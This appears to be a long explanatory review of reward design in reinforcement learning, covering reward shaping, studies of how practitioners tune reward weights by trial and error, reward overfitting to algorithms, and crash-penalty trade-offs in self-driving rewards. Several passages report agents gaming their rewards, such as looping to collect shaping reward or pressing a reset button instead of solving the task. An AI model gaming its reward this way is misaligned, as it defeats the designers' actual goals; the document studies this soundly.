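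Many algorithms store past steps and replay them during learning, which can also cause errors if the program revises the potential during training. Suppose a stored step went from a potential of 10 to one of 12, and a later revision doubles both. Without discounting, the shaping reward should now be 24 − 20 = 4. If the program updates only the potential of the state the agent arrived in, the reward becomes 24 − 10 = 14, and the terms along the trajectory no longer cancel. Bahrpeyma notes that updating both potentials avoids this error, but the reward then keeps changing, and the theorem doesn't cover how well a network learns from a changing reward.

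Some newer methods drop the potential-based form. A 2025 method by Forbes and colleagues, which Bahrpeyma also reviews, corrects a bonus during training so that actions that are worse under the task reward stay worse overall. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, this method kept the benefits of an exploration bonus, while earlier potential-based corrections did no better than exploring without shaping. The guarantee assumes that training settles on stable policies, and the correction relies on the agent's estimates, which can be wrong.

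Knox more conservatively advises designers to first write a reward that measures only outcomes, then add any shaping as a separate function and plot both returns during training. If the shaped return rises while the outcome return falls, the agent may have found a loop that collects shaping reward. Designers can also fade the shaping out as training goes on. Few seem to take such precautions. Knox found shaping in 13 of 19 papers on autonomous driving, and none of the eight shaped rewards he could examine in detail used a recognised safe method.

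### Faster learning, slower arms

Many dense rewards depend on the level of a score rather than the change in it. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a 2023 robotics paper, calls this direct reward shaping. These rewards do not cancel over time, because the agent receives the score again at every step. Examples include the distance reward for the robot arm in *Reach* and the dense reward that Vasan and colleagues compared with two sparser ones.

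The task was to move the fingertip of a simulated two-jointed arm quickly to a target on a flat surface and keep it there. The easy version had a bigger target than the hard one.

| Reward | At each step | End of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding | 1 inside the target, otherwise minus the distance to it | After 1,000 steps |
| Contact | 1 inside the target, otherwise 0 | After 1,000 steps |
| Minimum-time | −1 | When the fingertip is in the target and almost still |

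Under the minimum-time reward, the episode continues after the agent runs out of time. The arm moves to a new starting position, the target stays where it was, and the step count continues, with a penalty added for the time the reset takes. If the limit is 100 steps and the penalty is 20, an agent that times out three times and then succeeds in 25 steps has a return of −385.

Vasan and colleagues trained 30 agents on each reward for both versions of the task, with the same algorithm and settings. Agents learned fastest with the guiding reward, somewhat slower with the contact reward, and slowest with the minimum-time reward, where learning also varied most between runs. Anyone who looked only at the learning curves would have picked the guiding reward.

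The final policies ranked differently when the researchers tested each one on 500 episodes of 5,000 steps. Policies trained with the minimum-time reward reached the target about three times as fast as the others on the easy version and about twice as fast on the hard one. They also stayed in the target longer, earning more than 500 extra points at a rate of one per step.

The researchers then scored each group of policies on the rewards used to train the others. The minimum-time policies did about as well on the guiding reward as the guiding policies in the easy version of the task, and better in the hard one. Agents from the other two groups did poorly on the minimum-time task because they struggled to bring the fingertip almost to a stop.

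Vasan and colleagues warn that guiding rewards can bias the solutions an agent finds, but a guiding reward with the wrong best policy can't fully explain these results. If agents that never saw the guiding reward earned more of it than agents trained on it, something about the training must have kept the second group from finding its best policy. The guiding reward also favours a quick arrival, since at each step outside the target the agent loses reward equal to its distance and misses out on a point.

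The setups also differed in ways other than the reward. Minimum-time agents had to stop in the target to finish, and they got a new starting position after each time-out. Because the experiment compares three complete task setups, we can't tell how much of the advantage came from the −1s.

Sparse rewards did less well in Oppliger and colleagues' crystal experiment, where the agents trained on them only caught up with those trained on dense rewards. One possible reason is that the dense reward was for the change in the angle, which makes it nearly potential-based. The reward is divided by the square root of the step number, so the gains from turning closer and the losses from turning back don't quite cancel. In their example of a crystal that starts 40 degrees off, turning it 10 degrees closer and 10 degrees back for all 50 turns would earn about 13 points, compared with 100 for reaching the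 target, so the agent is unlikely to learn to do this instead. But the two experiments differ in many other ways, so this explanation is only a guess.

### Ten chance successes

Vasan and colleagues' rule of thumb is to run the untrained policy for 20,000 steps and check that it reaches the goal at least 10 times on average. Their algorithm stores the last 100,000 steps and learns from random batches of 256. At 10 successes per 20,000 steps, the stored steps include about 50 successes, and about one batch in eight contains a success.

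A designer can often increase the number of chance successes by changing the time limit. A long limit gives the agent more time to reach the goal, but the agent may spend that time stuck. A short limit gives it more fresh starts. In simulations with the arm and with a ball-in-cup game, again with 30 runs per setting, time limits that produced more chance successes also led to better learning. Because a time-out doesn't end the episode, the designer can adjust the limit without changing the task.

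Vasan and colleagues then used the rule to set up four tasks on real robots, which learned from camera images with the minimum-time reward:

| Robot | Task | Average chance successes in 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Franka arm | Bring its camera close to a bean bag | 7.8 to 13.0, depending on the time limit |
| UR5 arm | Move the fingertip to a red target on a screen | 14.4 |
| Create mobile robot | Drive to a green sticky note | 18.8 |
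| Vector mobile robot | Find its charger | 11.0 |

For the Franka arm, limits of three and six seconds gave about 13 successes each, and a limit of 30 seconds gave 7.8. All four robots learned their tasks in each of five runs. Vector took longest, at about 4.4 hours of experience, not counting resets and battery charging. These results support using the rule to predict that training will work, but they provide little evidence about tasks below the threshold, since the researchers chose time limits that met it.

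They also compared the two arms' minimum-time policies with policies trained on an existing guiding reward, which gave more points the larger and more central the target was in the camera image. The minimum-time policies kept the target in view longer but reached it only marginally faster. The real arms did not show the two- and threefold gains in speed seen in the simulations.

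## How designers tune weights by trial and error

Most designers choose some weights, train an agent, watch what it does, change the weights and train again. Few derive their weights from a theory of shaping. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) calls this trial-and-error loop iterative reward design and mentions its joke name, "graduate student descent", a play on gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks.

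Trial and error is slow because it is hard to tell from a set of weights how an agent will behave after training on them. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent that must reach a goal while avoiding three kinds of bad behaviour, including standing in lava and running out of energy, each with its own penalty weight. If a penalty is too small, the agent will accept it on the way to the goal, and if it is too large, the agent may learn to avoid the penalty and never reach the goal. Trying every combination of ten values for each weight would take 1,000 training runs. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, suspect that practitioners usually have a rough idea of how important each component is but struggle to get the exact ratios right.

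The best evidence on how people go about this comes from Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They surveyed 24 practitioners from two large companies and two American universities, all of whom had designed a reward function in the past year. Twenty-two of them (92%) had refined their latest one by trial and error. (An earlier survey of research on autonomous driving found the same in every paper it covered.) Few started from a blank page. Fifteen had begun with a reward that someone else had written, and the same number had used intuition about how the agent would learn. Only ten had started by specifying a performance objective. Respondents could choose several answers, as they could when Booth and colleagues asked how they judged a reward during tuning:

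| How they judged the reward | Respondents (of 24) |
|---|---|
| Watching the agent after training | 18 |
| Plotting a performance metric | 15 |
| Watching the agent during training | 12 |
| Plotting the return from the reward they were changing | 6 |
| Scoring example trajectories | 2 |

Nine of the 24 respondents didn't plot any performance metric. Seven had changed the reward to close a loophole they saw the agent exploit, which corrects which behavior is rewarded. Thirteen had changed it to help the agent learn after they saw it stop improving. Both kinds of edit go into the same set of numbers, so a later reader can't easily tell which weights describe the task and which were added to get the agent past a plateau.

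Language models can now run this trial-and-error loop too. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes one round in which a model wrote eight rewards for a simulated robot arm that had to press a button. The best reward produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded. Later rounds tend to bring smaller gains, probably because most of these rewards are weighted sums and the model mainly adjusts the coefficients. Somebody still has to check how the policies behave. One policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark but at one point pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

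### The Hungry-Thirsty grid

Booth and colleagues studied how people tune rewards under controlled conditions, using a small task called Hungry-Thirsty from Singh, Lewis and Barto's *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). The task is simple enough that a computer can work out the best policy for any reward.

The agent lives on a square grid with some internal walls. Food is in one corner and water in another, and their places change between training runs. At each step, the agent can move one square, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food and only if the agent isn't thirsty, and it relieves hunger for one step. Drinking works only at the water. After drinking, the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the task metric is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry.

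A good agent therefore drinks, walks to the food, eats until it gets thirsty and walks back. Water has no value in itself, but the agent can't keep eating without it.

The designer sets four weights, one for each condition the agent can be in: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, or neither. Each weight multiplies a component that is 1 when the agent is in that condition and 0 otherwise. With the weights in this order, the sparse reward is [0, 0, 1, 1], which matches the task metric exactly because it counts the steps without hunger. To encourage drinking, the designer can raise the second weight so that the agent also gets some reward when it is hungry but not thirsty.

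### Thirty experts, one hour each

Booth and colleagues recruited 30 people from four American research universities and gave each an hour and $40. The participants had to choose the four reward numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings, and train the best agent they could. They could also multiply all four numbers by a scaling factor. While an agent trained, the participant saw three graphs: the task metric, the return under the participant's own reward, and a map of where the agent spent its time. Everyone had to train at least three agents and then submit one combination. The ten best submissions earned a $10 bonus.

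The participants thought aloud while an experimenter took notes. The researchers labelled every statement and grouped the 990 labels into themes. Participants relied on intuition, trial and error, reasoning about what the agent had done wrong, and things they had heard. One said, "I've heard that reward scaling is pretty important." Another set three of the numbers by comparing how bad each condition was and gave the fourth "some arbitrary small value". Half of the experts pointed to a specific error at least once before changing their reward.

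The participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and all but two tried more than one. 97% used a shaped reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the sparse one. They could have entered the sparse reward, [0, 0, 1, 1], and spent the hour on other settings. They may have shaped the reward out of habit, since shaping helps on harder tasks, where a sparse reward often fails.

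The researchers checked each submitted reward by computing its best policy directly from the rules of the grid, using the participant's chosen discount factor. This prevented luck in training from affecting the results. A reward counted as valid in a given layout if its best policy kept the agent fed for as many steps as the best policy for the sparse reward. The first 12 participants struggled with a six-by-six grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 a four-by-four grid.

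| Grid | Steps between food and water, easiest and hardest layouts | Valid in the easiest layout | Valid in the hardest layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six by six | 5 and 16 | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Four by four | 3 and 9 | 15 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| Both | | 25 of 30 (83%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |

So just over half of the participants submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least one layout. They could see the task metric the whole time, but it only covered the layouts they happened to get. Someone who trained three or four agents may never have seen a hard layout.

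"Expert" is a somewhat generous term for the participants, who needed only a thorough course in reinforcement learning to qualify. Seventeen were PhD students, five were master's students, seven were advanced undergraduates and one was a postdoctoral researcher. People who design rewards professionally might do better, and so might anyone given more than an hour. However, few real tasks have only four numbers to set and a goal that fits in one sentence.

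### Ranking states instead of adding up rewards

Most of the experts (83%) said they ranked the conditions from best to worst. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time, or that it matters how often the agent is in each condition. One participant, P25, gave a reward of 1.0 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and −1.0 for being both, reasoning that avoiding thirst was more important than avoiding hunger.

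This is a sensible ranking of how well off the agent is at a given moment. But suppose the food is nine steps from the water. An agent that stays at the water and drinks at every step never eats, so it is always hungry and never thirsty. It gets 0.3 points per step, or 60 points over an episode.

To eat, the agent has to walk nine steps, and it has only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of getting there before it becomes thirsty. If it gets there in time, it can eat for ten steps on average. The last of these steps leaves it fed but thirsty, and it has to walk back.

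| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward per step | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Eat until thirsty | 10 on average | 1, and −0.35 on the last step | 8.65 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −1 | −9 |
| Drink | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Whole trip** | **29** | | **2.65** |
| Stay at the water instead | 29 | 0.3 | 8.7 |

Even a successful trip earns less than a third of what the agent gets for staying at the water. A trip interrupted by thirst is worse, because the agent walks back without eating. Leaving the food early doesn't help. Each bite has a 90% chance of earning 0.7 points more than a step at the water, and a 10% chance of earning 0.65 less and starting a nine-step walk, where each step earns 1.3 points less than staying at the water. On average, a bite therefore earns about 0.6 points less than a step at the water (0.63 − 0.065 − 1.17). The best policy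 is to drink forever, as Booth and colleagues report.

When the food is only three steps away, the agent loses far fewer points on the walk back, and a bite is worth 0.63 − 0.065 − 0.39, or about +0.18 points. By the same arithmetic, leaving the water is then slightly better than staying, even counting the trips that thirst cuts short. The ranking of the four conditions hasn't changed, but the best policy has, because it depends on how long the agent must spend in each condition to reach another, which a ranking doesn't show.

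The 0.3 was presumably meant as a hint that drinking is useful, but the agent gets it at every step when it isn't thirsty. A potential-based version would add a reward once, when the agent quenched its thirst, and subtract it when the agent became thirsty again.

Another participant, P23, knew about this problem but did not avoid it. P23 explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty "is not the way to go", since the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. Yet P23's reward, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], gives half a point per step for that condition. This reward was valid when the food was near the water, but when they were far apart, the best policy was to stay hungry at the water.

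Booth and colleagues conclude that this short-sighted way of judging states was the main cause of the invalid rewards. That seems likely, and in 2015 Knox and Stone had seen the same tendency in non-experts who trained agents by giving feedback. But the conclusion depends on interpreting what people said aloud, and some may have thought about sums without mentioning them. The counts of valid and invalid rewards are firmer evidence.

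Few studies have followed up on how often practitioners make such mistakes without help. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), 11 practitioners chose between pairs of rewards, some of which came from Booth and colleagues' data. In the Lunar Lander study by Muslimani and colleagues, another group of 11 set weights from scratch. Both studies were small, and their main purpose was to test a tool that helps designers.

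### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

Even when the policy that earns the most reward is the one the designer wants, the reward can work badly with a particular learning algorithm. If a designer tunes the reward by repeatedly training with one algorithm, the reward may work well with that algorithm and few others. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, a term that usually describes a model that does well on its training data and badly on new data.

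Their definition compares two rewards, r₁ and r₂. A learning context is a task together with an algorithm and its settings. Let D₁ be the contexts in which the designer tested the rewards and D the wider range in which someone might use them. Let M(r, D) be the average score, on the task metric, of policies trained with reward r in those contexts. Then r₁ is overfit to D₁ if there is some r₂ for which

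M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁) and M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D)

In other words, r₁ wins where the designer tested it and loses overall.

To find out how common this is, the researchers let each of the four numbers take one of nine values between −1 and 1, which makes 6,561 combinations. They threw out those that plainly favored sitting at the water, leaving 5,196. They trained ten agents on each reward with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of value estimates, and repeated this with different discount factors and learning rates. (The learning rate sets how far each new experience moves the agent's estimates.) Then they ranked the rewards by the task metric under each setting and compared the rankings.

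Training so many agents would have taken too long for algorithms that use neural networks, so for these the researchers used 107 rewards that the 30 experts had written during their sessions, all valid in the easy layouts. They trained agents on each reward with PPO, A2C, DDQN and Q-learning.

They measured agreement between two rankings of the rewards with Kendall's tau. Leaving ties aside, tau is the share of reward pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

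| What differed | Number of rewards | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO or A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO or Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| A2C or DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| PPO or DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| DDQN or Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
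| A2C or Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

These correlations are very low. A tau of 0.07 means that if one reward beats another at a discount factor of 0.99, it has about a 53.5% chance of also doing so at 0.8. With only 107 rewards, two unrelated rankings could easily produce a tau of 0.13 or -0.13 by chance, so the exact figures in the lower rows mean little. But if the algorithms agreed strongly, the taus would be clearly higher.

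Some of the disagreement has causes other than ordinary overfitting. A different discount factor can change the best policy, and so in effect the task. Food nine steps away is worth 91% of its full value at a discount factor of 0.99, 13% at 0.8 and 0.2% at 0.5. The learning rate doesn't affect the best policy, so the 0.11 in the learning rate row is cleaner evidence of overfitting. Some of the disagreement is also due to chance, because each score is an average of only ten runs, and even two repeats with identical settings wouldn't give identical rankings.

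The researchers reran the most extreme cases to check them. With the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], DDQN had originally scored 232,055 and A2C 107, where the score is the total number of fed steps over 5,000 training episodes. That is about 46 fed steps per episode for DDQN and about one every 47 episodes for A2C. In 30 further runs, DDQN averaged about 139,000 and A2C about 15,000. The gap shrank by roughly half, as one would expect for a case picked for being extreme, but DDQN still scored about nine times as high.

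Sparse rewards also did well in some of the experiments. The top reward at a discount factor of 0.99 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5]. This is the sparse reward, [0, 0, 1, 1], multiplied by 0.55, with 0.05 then subtracted from each number, so the two have the same best policy in episodes of a fixed 200 steps. The researchers retrained agents with the top rewards from different settings, 1,000 times each, and compared the rewards in 18 pairs. In 16 of them, the reward that had ranked first under a given setting did better there than the other. Both exceptions involved the top reward from 0.99, which did at least as well at discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8 as the rewards that had ranked first there. It did clearly worse than the other reward when the learning rate went up to 0.25. Among the 107 rewards that experts had written, [0, 0, 1, 1] was the best for both PPO and A2C.

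### Did the experts overfit?

By Booth and colleagues' main measure, 15 of 22 experts (68%) submitted an overfit reward. The 22 were those who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layout. The researchers trained agents on every reward each expert had tried, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. They counted the submitted reward as overfit if, with any of the three algorithms, a reward the expert had rejected scored at least 20,000 points more, which is an average of four more fed steps per episode over 5,000 episodes.

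P20, for example, tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031. Dividing the submitted reward by 100 gives [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1], which is fairly similar to the rejected one. So most of the drop probably came from the scale of the numbers, since very large rewards can make a neural network's training unstable unless someone adjusts the learning rate.

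The 68% figure probably overestimates overfitting. A typical participant had tried about three other rewards, and each was compared with the submitted one three times. When rankings vary this much between algorithms, at least one of those nine comparisons will often favor a rejected reward. The test also did not take into account the algorithm that the participant had chosen, so it shows only that a rejected reward did better elsewhere. By definition, overfitting also requires that the submitted reward did better where the participant had tested it. Without that check, a participant who chose badly among the rewards they tried would count as having overfit.

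The researchers also report a stricter measure, which compares average scores over the three algorithms. By that measure, 11 of 24 experts (46%) rejected a reward that was better by at least 20,000 points. Both figures depend on where the researchers set the threshold, so the exact share is uncertain, but it is fair to say that many participants passed over a more widely useful reward.

All of this comes from one small grid, but other tasks provide some evidence that weights and algorithm settings depend on each other, to very different degrees. Dierkes and colleagues trained PPO to land quickly in Lunar Lander, combining 100 values of a reward weight with 100 values of an algorithm setting and running each combination ten times. The best weight for distance varied strongly with the settings. The best weight for speed varied less, and the best weight for tilt stayed close to zero. They also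 used the SAC algorithm to train a simulated humanoid to walk as far as possible. The typical score was 3,273 with the defaults, 5,284 after tuning only the weights, 4,881 after tuning only the settings, and 6,033 after tuning both together. On Lunar Lander and a simpler walking robot, tuning both together generally brought no further gain.

In *LLM-Empowered State Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), however, a language model wrote extra rewards and inputs for agents that learned with an algorithm called TD3, and these also improved results when the researchers used them with PPO and SAC. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from the rewards. The result is also compatible with the low correlations in Hungry-Thirsty, because a reward can help with several algorithms without being the best choice for any of them. But it suggests that a reward tuned with one algorithm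 is often worth trying with another.

### Defining the reward twice

Booth and colleagues advise designers to define two rewards. One defines the task and stays fixed. The other is used for training and treated as a setting of the learning algorithm, like the learning rate, so designers can change it whenever the algorithm changes. This goes a little further than Knox's advice to keep shaping in a separate function, because designers can adjust or discard the whole training reward.

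Separating the reward used for training from a fixed reward used for evaluation would make research comparisons fairer. Suppose a team tunes a reward for its new algorithm, then removes one part of the algorithm to see whether that part helps. If performance falls, the part may be useful, or the reward may just suit the complete version better. The team can't tell which unless it retunes the training reward for the reduced version and judges both versions by the fixed reward.

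The advice assumes that someone can write the first version, the true metric. This takes one line in Hungry-Thirsty, but the researchers acknowledge that it is often hard. Even with a fixed task metric and a separate training reward, most of the 30 participants submitted a training reward that was wrong in some layout. To catch the error, they would have had to check the metric in the hard layouts too. Booth and colleagues also see their results as supporting inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, not a complete statement of it.

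The idea that the training reward and the goal can differ is older. Singh and colleagues started from evolution, which selects for reproductive success. Animals don't experience that success as such, but they do experience hunger, thirst and curiosity, which tend to lead to it. So the researchers separated the reward from fitness, a task metric that scores the agent's whole life by the designer's goal or, in evolution, by reproductive success. The optimal reward, which need not resemble fitness, is the one that leads a given agent to the highest average fitness across the environments it might face.

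They tested this by brute force, trying 3,240 rewards, each with several learning rates and amounts of random exploration. In the original Hungry-Thirsty, the agent lived for 75,000 steps without a break, and its fitness was the number of steps on which it wasn't hungry. The best reward, [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5], makes being both hungry and thirsty 0.04 points worse than being only hungry, although thirst doesn't directly affect fitness. Every reward that did better than the best reward that ignored thirst included some penalty of this kind, but only a narrow range of penalties worked well. When the penalty was too large, the agent kept itself from getting thirsty and ate too little, much as it would with P25's reward.

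Rewards that gave a positive number for being fed and zero otherwise did very badly. Singh and colleagues think this is because these rewards had no negative numbers to make the agent explore. The agent's value estimates start near zero, so if hungry steps have a small negative reward, the places it has tried soon look worse than the places it hasn't, and it goes exploring.

This may also explain why [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] did so well for Booth and colleagues. It includes the small penalty that encourages exploration but treats thirsty and non-thirsty agents alike. The two studies seem to disagree here, since the best reward in the earlier one did penalise thirst. Booth and colleagues' agents had 2,000 episodes of 200 steps, more than five times as much experience, so they may have needed a hint about water less. Their list of values also allowed a thirst penalty of 0.05 but not 0.04, and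 the useful range was narrow.

In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues gave the agent two boxes that could contain food. The food escaped unless the agent ate it on the step right after opening the box. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps, so the agent could not raise its fitness during that time. The best of about 54,000 reward functions was slightly higher when the agent was hungry with a box half open than when it was hungry otherwise. An agent with this reward spent the first half of its life opening boxes, so it could eat as soon as the food appeared. Agents whose reward depended only on eating had to learn about the boxes from scratch.

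Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that such a difference between reward and goal is useful when it makes up for the agent's limitations. They put an agent in a grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one. The designer's goal was for the agent to eat as many worms as possible. The agent planned a fixed number of steps ahead. If the worm was further away than that, every move looked equally good, and the agent wandered at random. Adding a reward for actions the agent hadn't taken recently made it search the corridors systematically.

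When the agent planned one to seven steps ahead, the added reward could help a great deal, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning. At eight steps or more, the agent could always plan far enough ahead to reach the worm, and the designer's own goal was the best reward. At zero steps, the added reward made no difference, because an agent that doesn't plan doesn't use any reward.

In another version, the agent could see the worm only when they were on the same square. An agent rewarded only for eating worms ate almost none, about 1/700 as many as an agent that moved at random. With the added reward, it ate about 12 times as many as the random agent, and roughly two thirds as many as an ideal agent that kept track of where it had already looked.

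On this view, we should expect a good training reward to depend on the algorithm, because different algorithms have different weaknesses. What Booth and colleagues call overfitting is then partly a sign that the reward is helping the algorithm learn. It becomes a problem when someone reuses the reward with another algorithm, or treats it as a statement of the goal. If learning algorithms keep improving, Sorg and colleagues' argument implies that designers will gain less from rewards that differ from what they want.

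Such rewards can also stop working when the environment changes. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), researchers used automated search to set 12 parameters of a reward based on an agent's internal needs, choosing the values that best served the task. They then added an action that reset those needs without penalty, which hadn't been available during the search. An agent trained on the searched reward did worse at the task than one trained on the task reward alone. The same group had earlier seen agents with a hand-written reward of this type learn to press a low-penalty reset button and stop solving the task, although solving it would have earned them more reward.

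## What a set of weights says about acceptable trade-offs

Reward weights set exchange rates between outcomes, so they also determine how much risk is worth taking for a given gain. A designer who tuned the weights by trial and error may never have calculated that level of risk. Knox and colleagues calculated it for reward functions in published research on self-driving cars, using two tests that need only a few estimated returns.

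The first test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car, so staying parked should have the higher return.

Under the reward published in 2017 with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, a car can score more by crashing than by staying parked. The reward gives 1 point per metre of progress and multiplies collision damage, which is measured from 0 to 1, by −0.00002. On a one-kilometre trip, a car that crashes halfway gets 500 points for distance and 3 for gaining speed, and loses 2 for leaving its lane and almost nothing for the crash. Its total is 501 points, compared with 0 for staying parked.

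A reward function can also penalise a parked car so heavily that crashing scores better. One reward function from 2020 subtracted 50 points for a crash but also penalised the car for going slower than its target speed. Knox and colleagues estimated that a car that stayed parked until time ran out would get a return of about −3,711, while one that crashed halfway would get 175.

### The crash rate that ties with staying parked

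A reward function can rank outcomes correctly and still favor reckless driving over staying parked. In an example from Knox's lecture, a successful trip has a return of 10, staying parked has a return of 0, and a crash has a return of −50. A policy that succeeds on 90% of trips and crashes on the rest averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points, more than the 0 for staying parked.

The second test finds the crash rate at which the two tie. If the car succeeds with probability p and otherwise crashes, its average return is p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash). Setting this equal to the return for staying parked, or idle, gives

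G(idle) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

and solving for p gives

p = [G(idle) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(crash)]

With returns of 0 for not driving, 10 for a trip without a crash and −50 for a crash, p is 50/60, or 5/6. A policy that crashes on one trip in six has the same expected return as not driving, and one that crashes slightly less often has a higher one. Knox and colleagues call p the indifference point.

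To compare this with human driving, they convert it to distance. At the indifference point, the car completes p/(1 − p) trips for every crash, and the trip with the crash covers half the route:

km per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

In the example, that is five successful trips and half of another, or 5.5 km per collision if a trip is one kilometre long. The ratio p/(1 − p) also equals what the car loses by crashing divided by what it gains by succeeding, both compared with staying parked. So if success is still worth 10 points, a designer who wants at least 100,000 km per collision on these trips would have to set the return for crashing at about −1,000,000.

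### Nineteen papers on self-driving cars

Besides finding shaping in 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed, Knox and colleagues examined ten of the papers in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers, and could estimate the returns for nine. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. The other two passed the first test:

| | Driving through a crowd (2019) | Crossing an intersection (2018) |
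|---|---|---|
| Return for crashing halfway | −2,342 | −10.1 |
| Return for staying parked | −120 | −1 |
| Return for success | −31.4 | 0.8 |
| Indifference point, p | 0.962 | 0.835 |
| Trip length | 40 m | 20 m |
| Distance per collision | 1.02 km | 0.11 km |

(The paper prints the first crash return as −515.71, but the assumptions listed with it give about −2,342, which also matches its value of p.)

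Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving would be acceptable with about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as Knox and colleagues roughly estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. All eight teams that described their process had tuned the reward by hand.

The comparison with teenagers is somewhat unfair. One of the seven rewards that failed the first test was for a racing game. The two that passed were for very short trips through difficult spots, while the human figures cover all kinds of driving. But the stricter reward's ratio of 25 successes per crash, applied to one-kilometre trips, would still require only about 26 km per collision, compared with roughly 2,000 km for the drunk teenagers.

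Newer rewards can be just as lenient. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes a reward of 25 points for success, −10 for hitting another vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Two collisions with pedestrians therefore carry the same total penalty as three with vehicles. Counting only these terms, a policy that hits a pedestrian on five trips out of eight and succeeds on the other three scores zero, the same as staying parked.

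An indifference point shows which risks a reward makes worth taking, but it doesn't predict how often a trained car will crash. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained a driving policy that takes its reward weights as an input, which let them change the weights without retraining it. Reaching the goal earned 1 point. With the "normal" weights, a crash at average speed lost about 3.9 points, so a car that crashed on one trip in five and reached the goal on the rest would score about the same as one that stayed parked, ignoring the smaller reward components. The policy caused a collision on only 3.7% of trips. When they cut the main crash weight to a tenth of its normal value, the rate rose only to 4.9%. The part of the penalty that depended on speed stayed in place, and a car that crashed still lost its chance of reaching the goal.

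### Would a heavier penalty keep the car parked?

Researchers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties low. Early in training, a car crashes often. If half its trips succeed, with a return of 10, and half end in a crash, with a return of −50, it averages −20 points and does better by staying parked. It may then stop driving and never get the practice it needs. With a crash return of −5, it would average 2.5 points and keep driving. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns of a milder version of this problem, in which lane-keeping and safety rewards together teach a car to follow slow vehicles indefinitely.

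*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) uses a small penalty for this reason. Its reward gives up to 100 points for completing the route, and a collision ends the run and subtracts only 1 point. A car that crashes halfway gets about 49 points and a parked car gets about 0, so the reward fails the first test. The main loss from a crash is the points the car could have earned on the rest of the route. That is 90 points if it crashes after a tenth of the route, but only 10 if it crashes with a tenth left.

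Jaeger and colleagues point out that the best possible policy under their reward finishes every route without breaking any rules, which is also what their benchmark measures. The reward's tolerance for crashes still matters when the car can't avoid all risk, and their trained policy did crash. They also found that cars trained with large batches on an older reward, which added up points for speed, position and direction, got stuck and didn't drive at all on many routes. But those cars were earning points for position and direction while standing still, so this isn't evidence that a heavy crash penalty kept them from driving.

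Knox and colleagues reply that a penalty can start small and grow as the car's driving improves. The designer sets the final weight in advance, based on how much risk is acceptable in the real world, and treats the lower weights as temporary shaping. The designer could also start from a policy that already drives reasonably well. Both ideas are sensible, but Knox and colleagues left demonstrating them to later work.

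Someone still has to choose the final weight. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, since governments already put a price on small changes in the risk of death. For 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued each death prevented at $11.6 million. If a trip is worth $20 to a passenger, one death offsets the value of 580,000 trips.

### A compromise that no weights select

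Some preferences don't fit into a weighted sum at all. Suppose a designer can choose among three policies, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for speed and comfort. Many people would choose the third, because it is the only one that isn't terrible in some way. But if the weight on speed is w and the weight on comfort is 1 − w, the weighted sums are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4:

| Weight on speed | Fast (10, 0) | Comfortable (0, 10) | Balanced (4, 4) |
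|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.49 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 4.0 |
| 0.51 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 4.0 |
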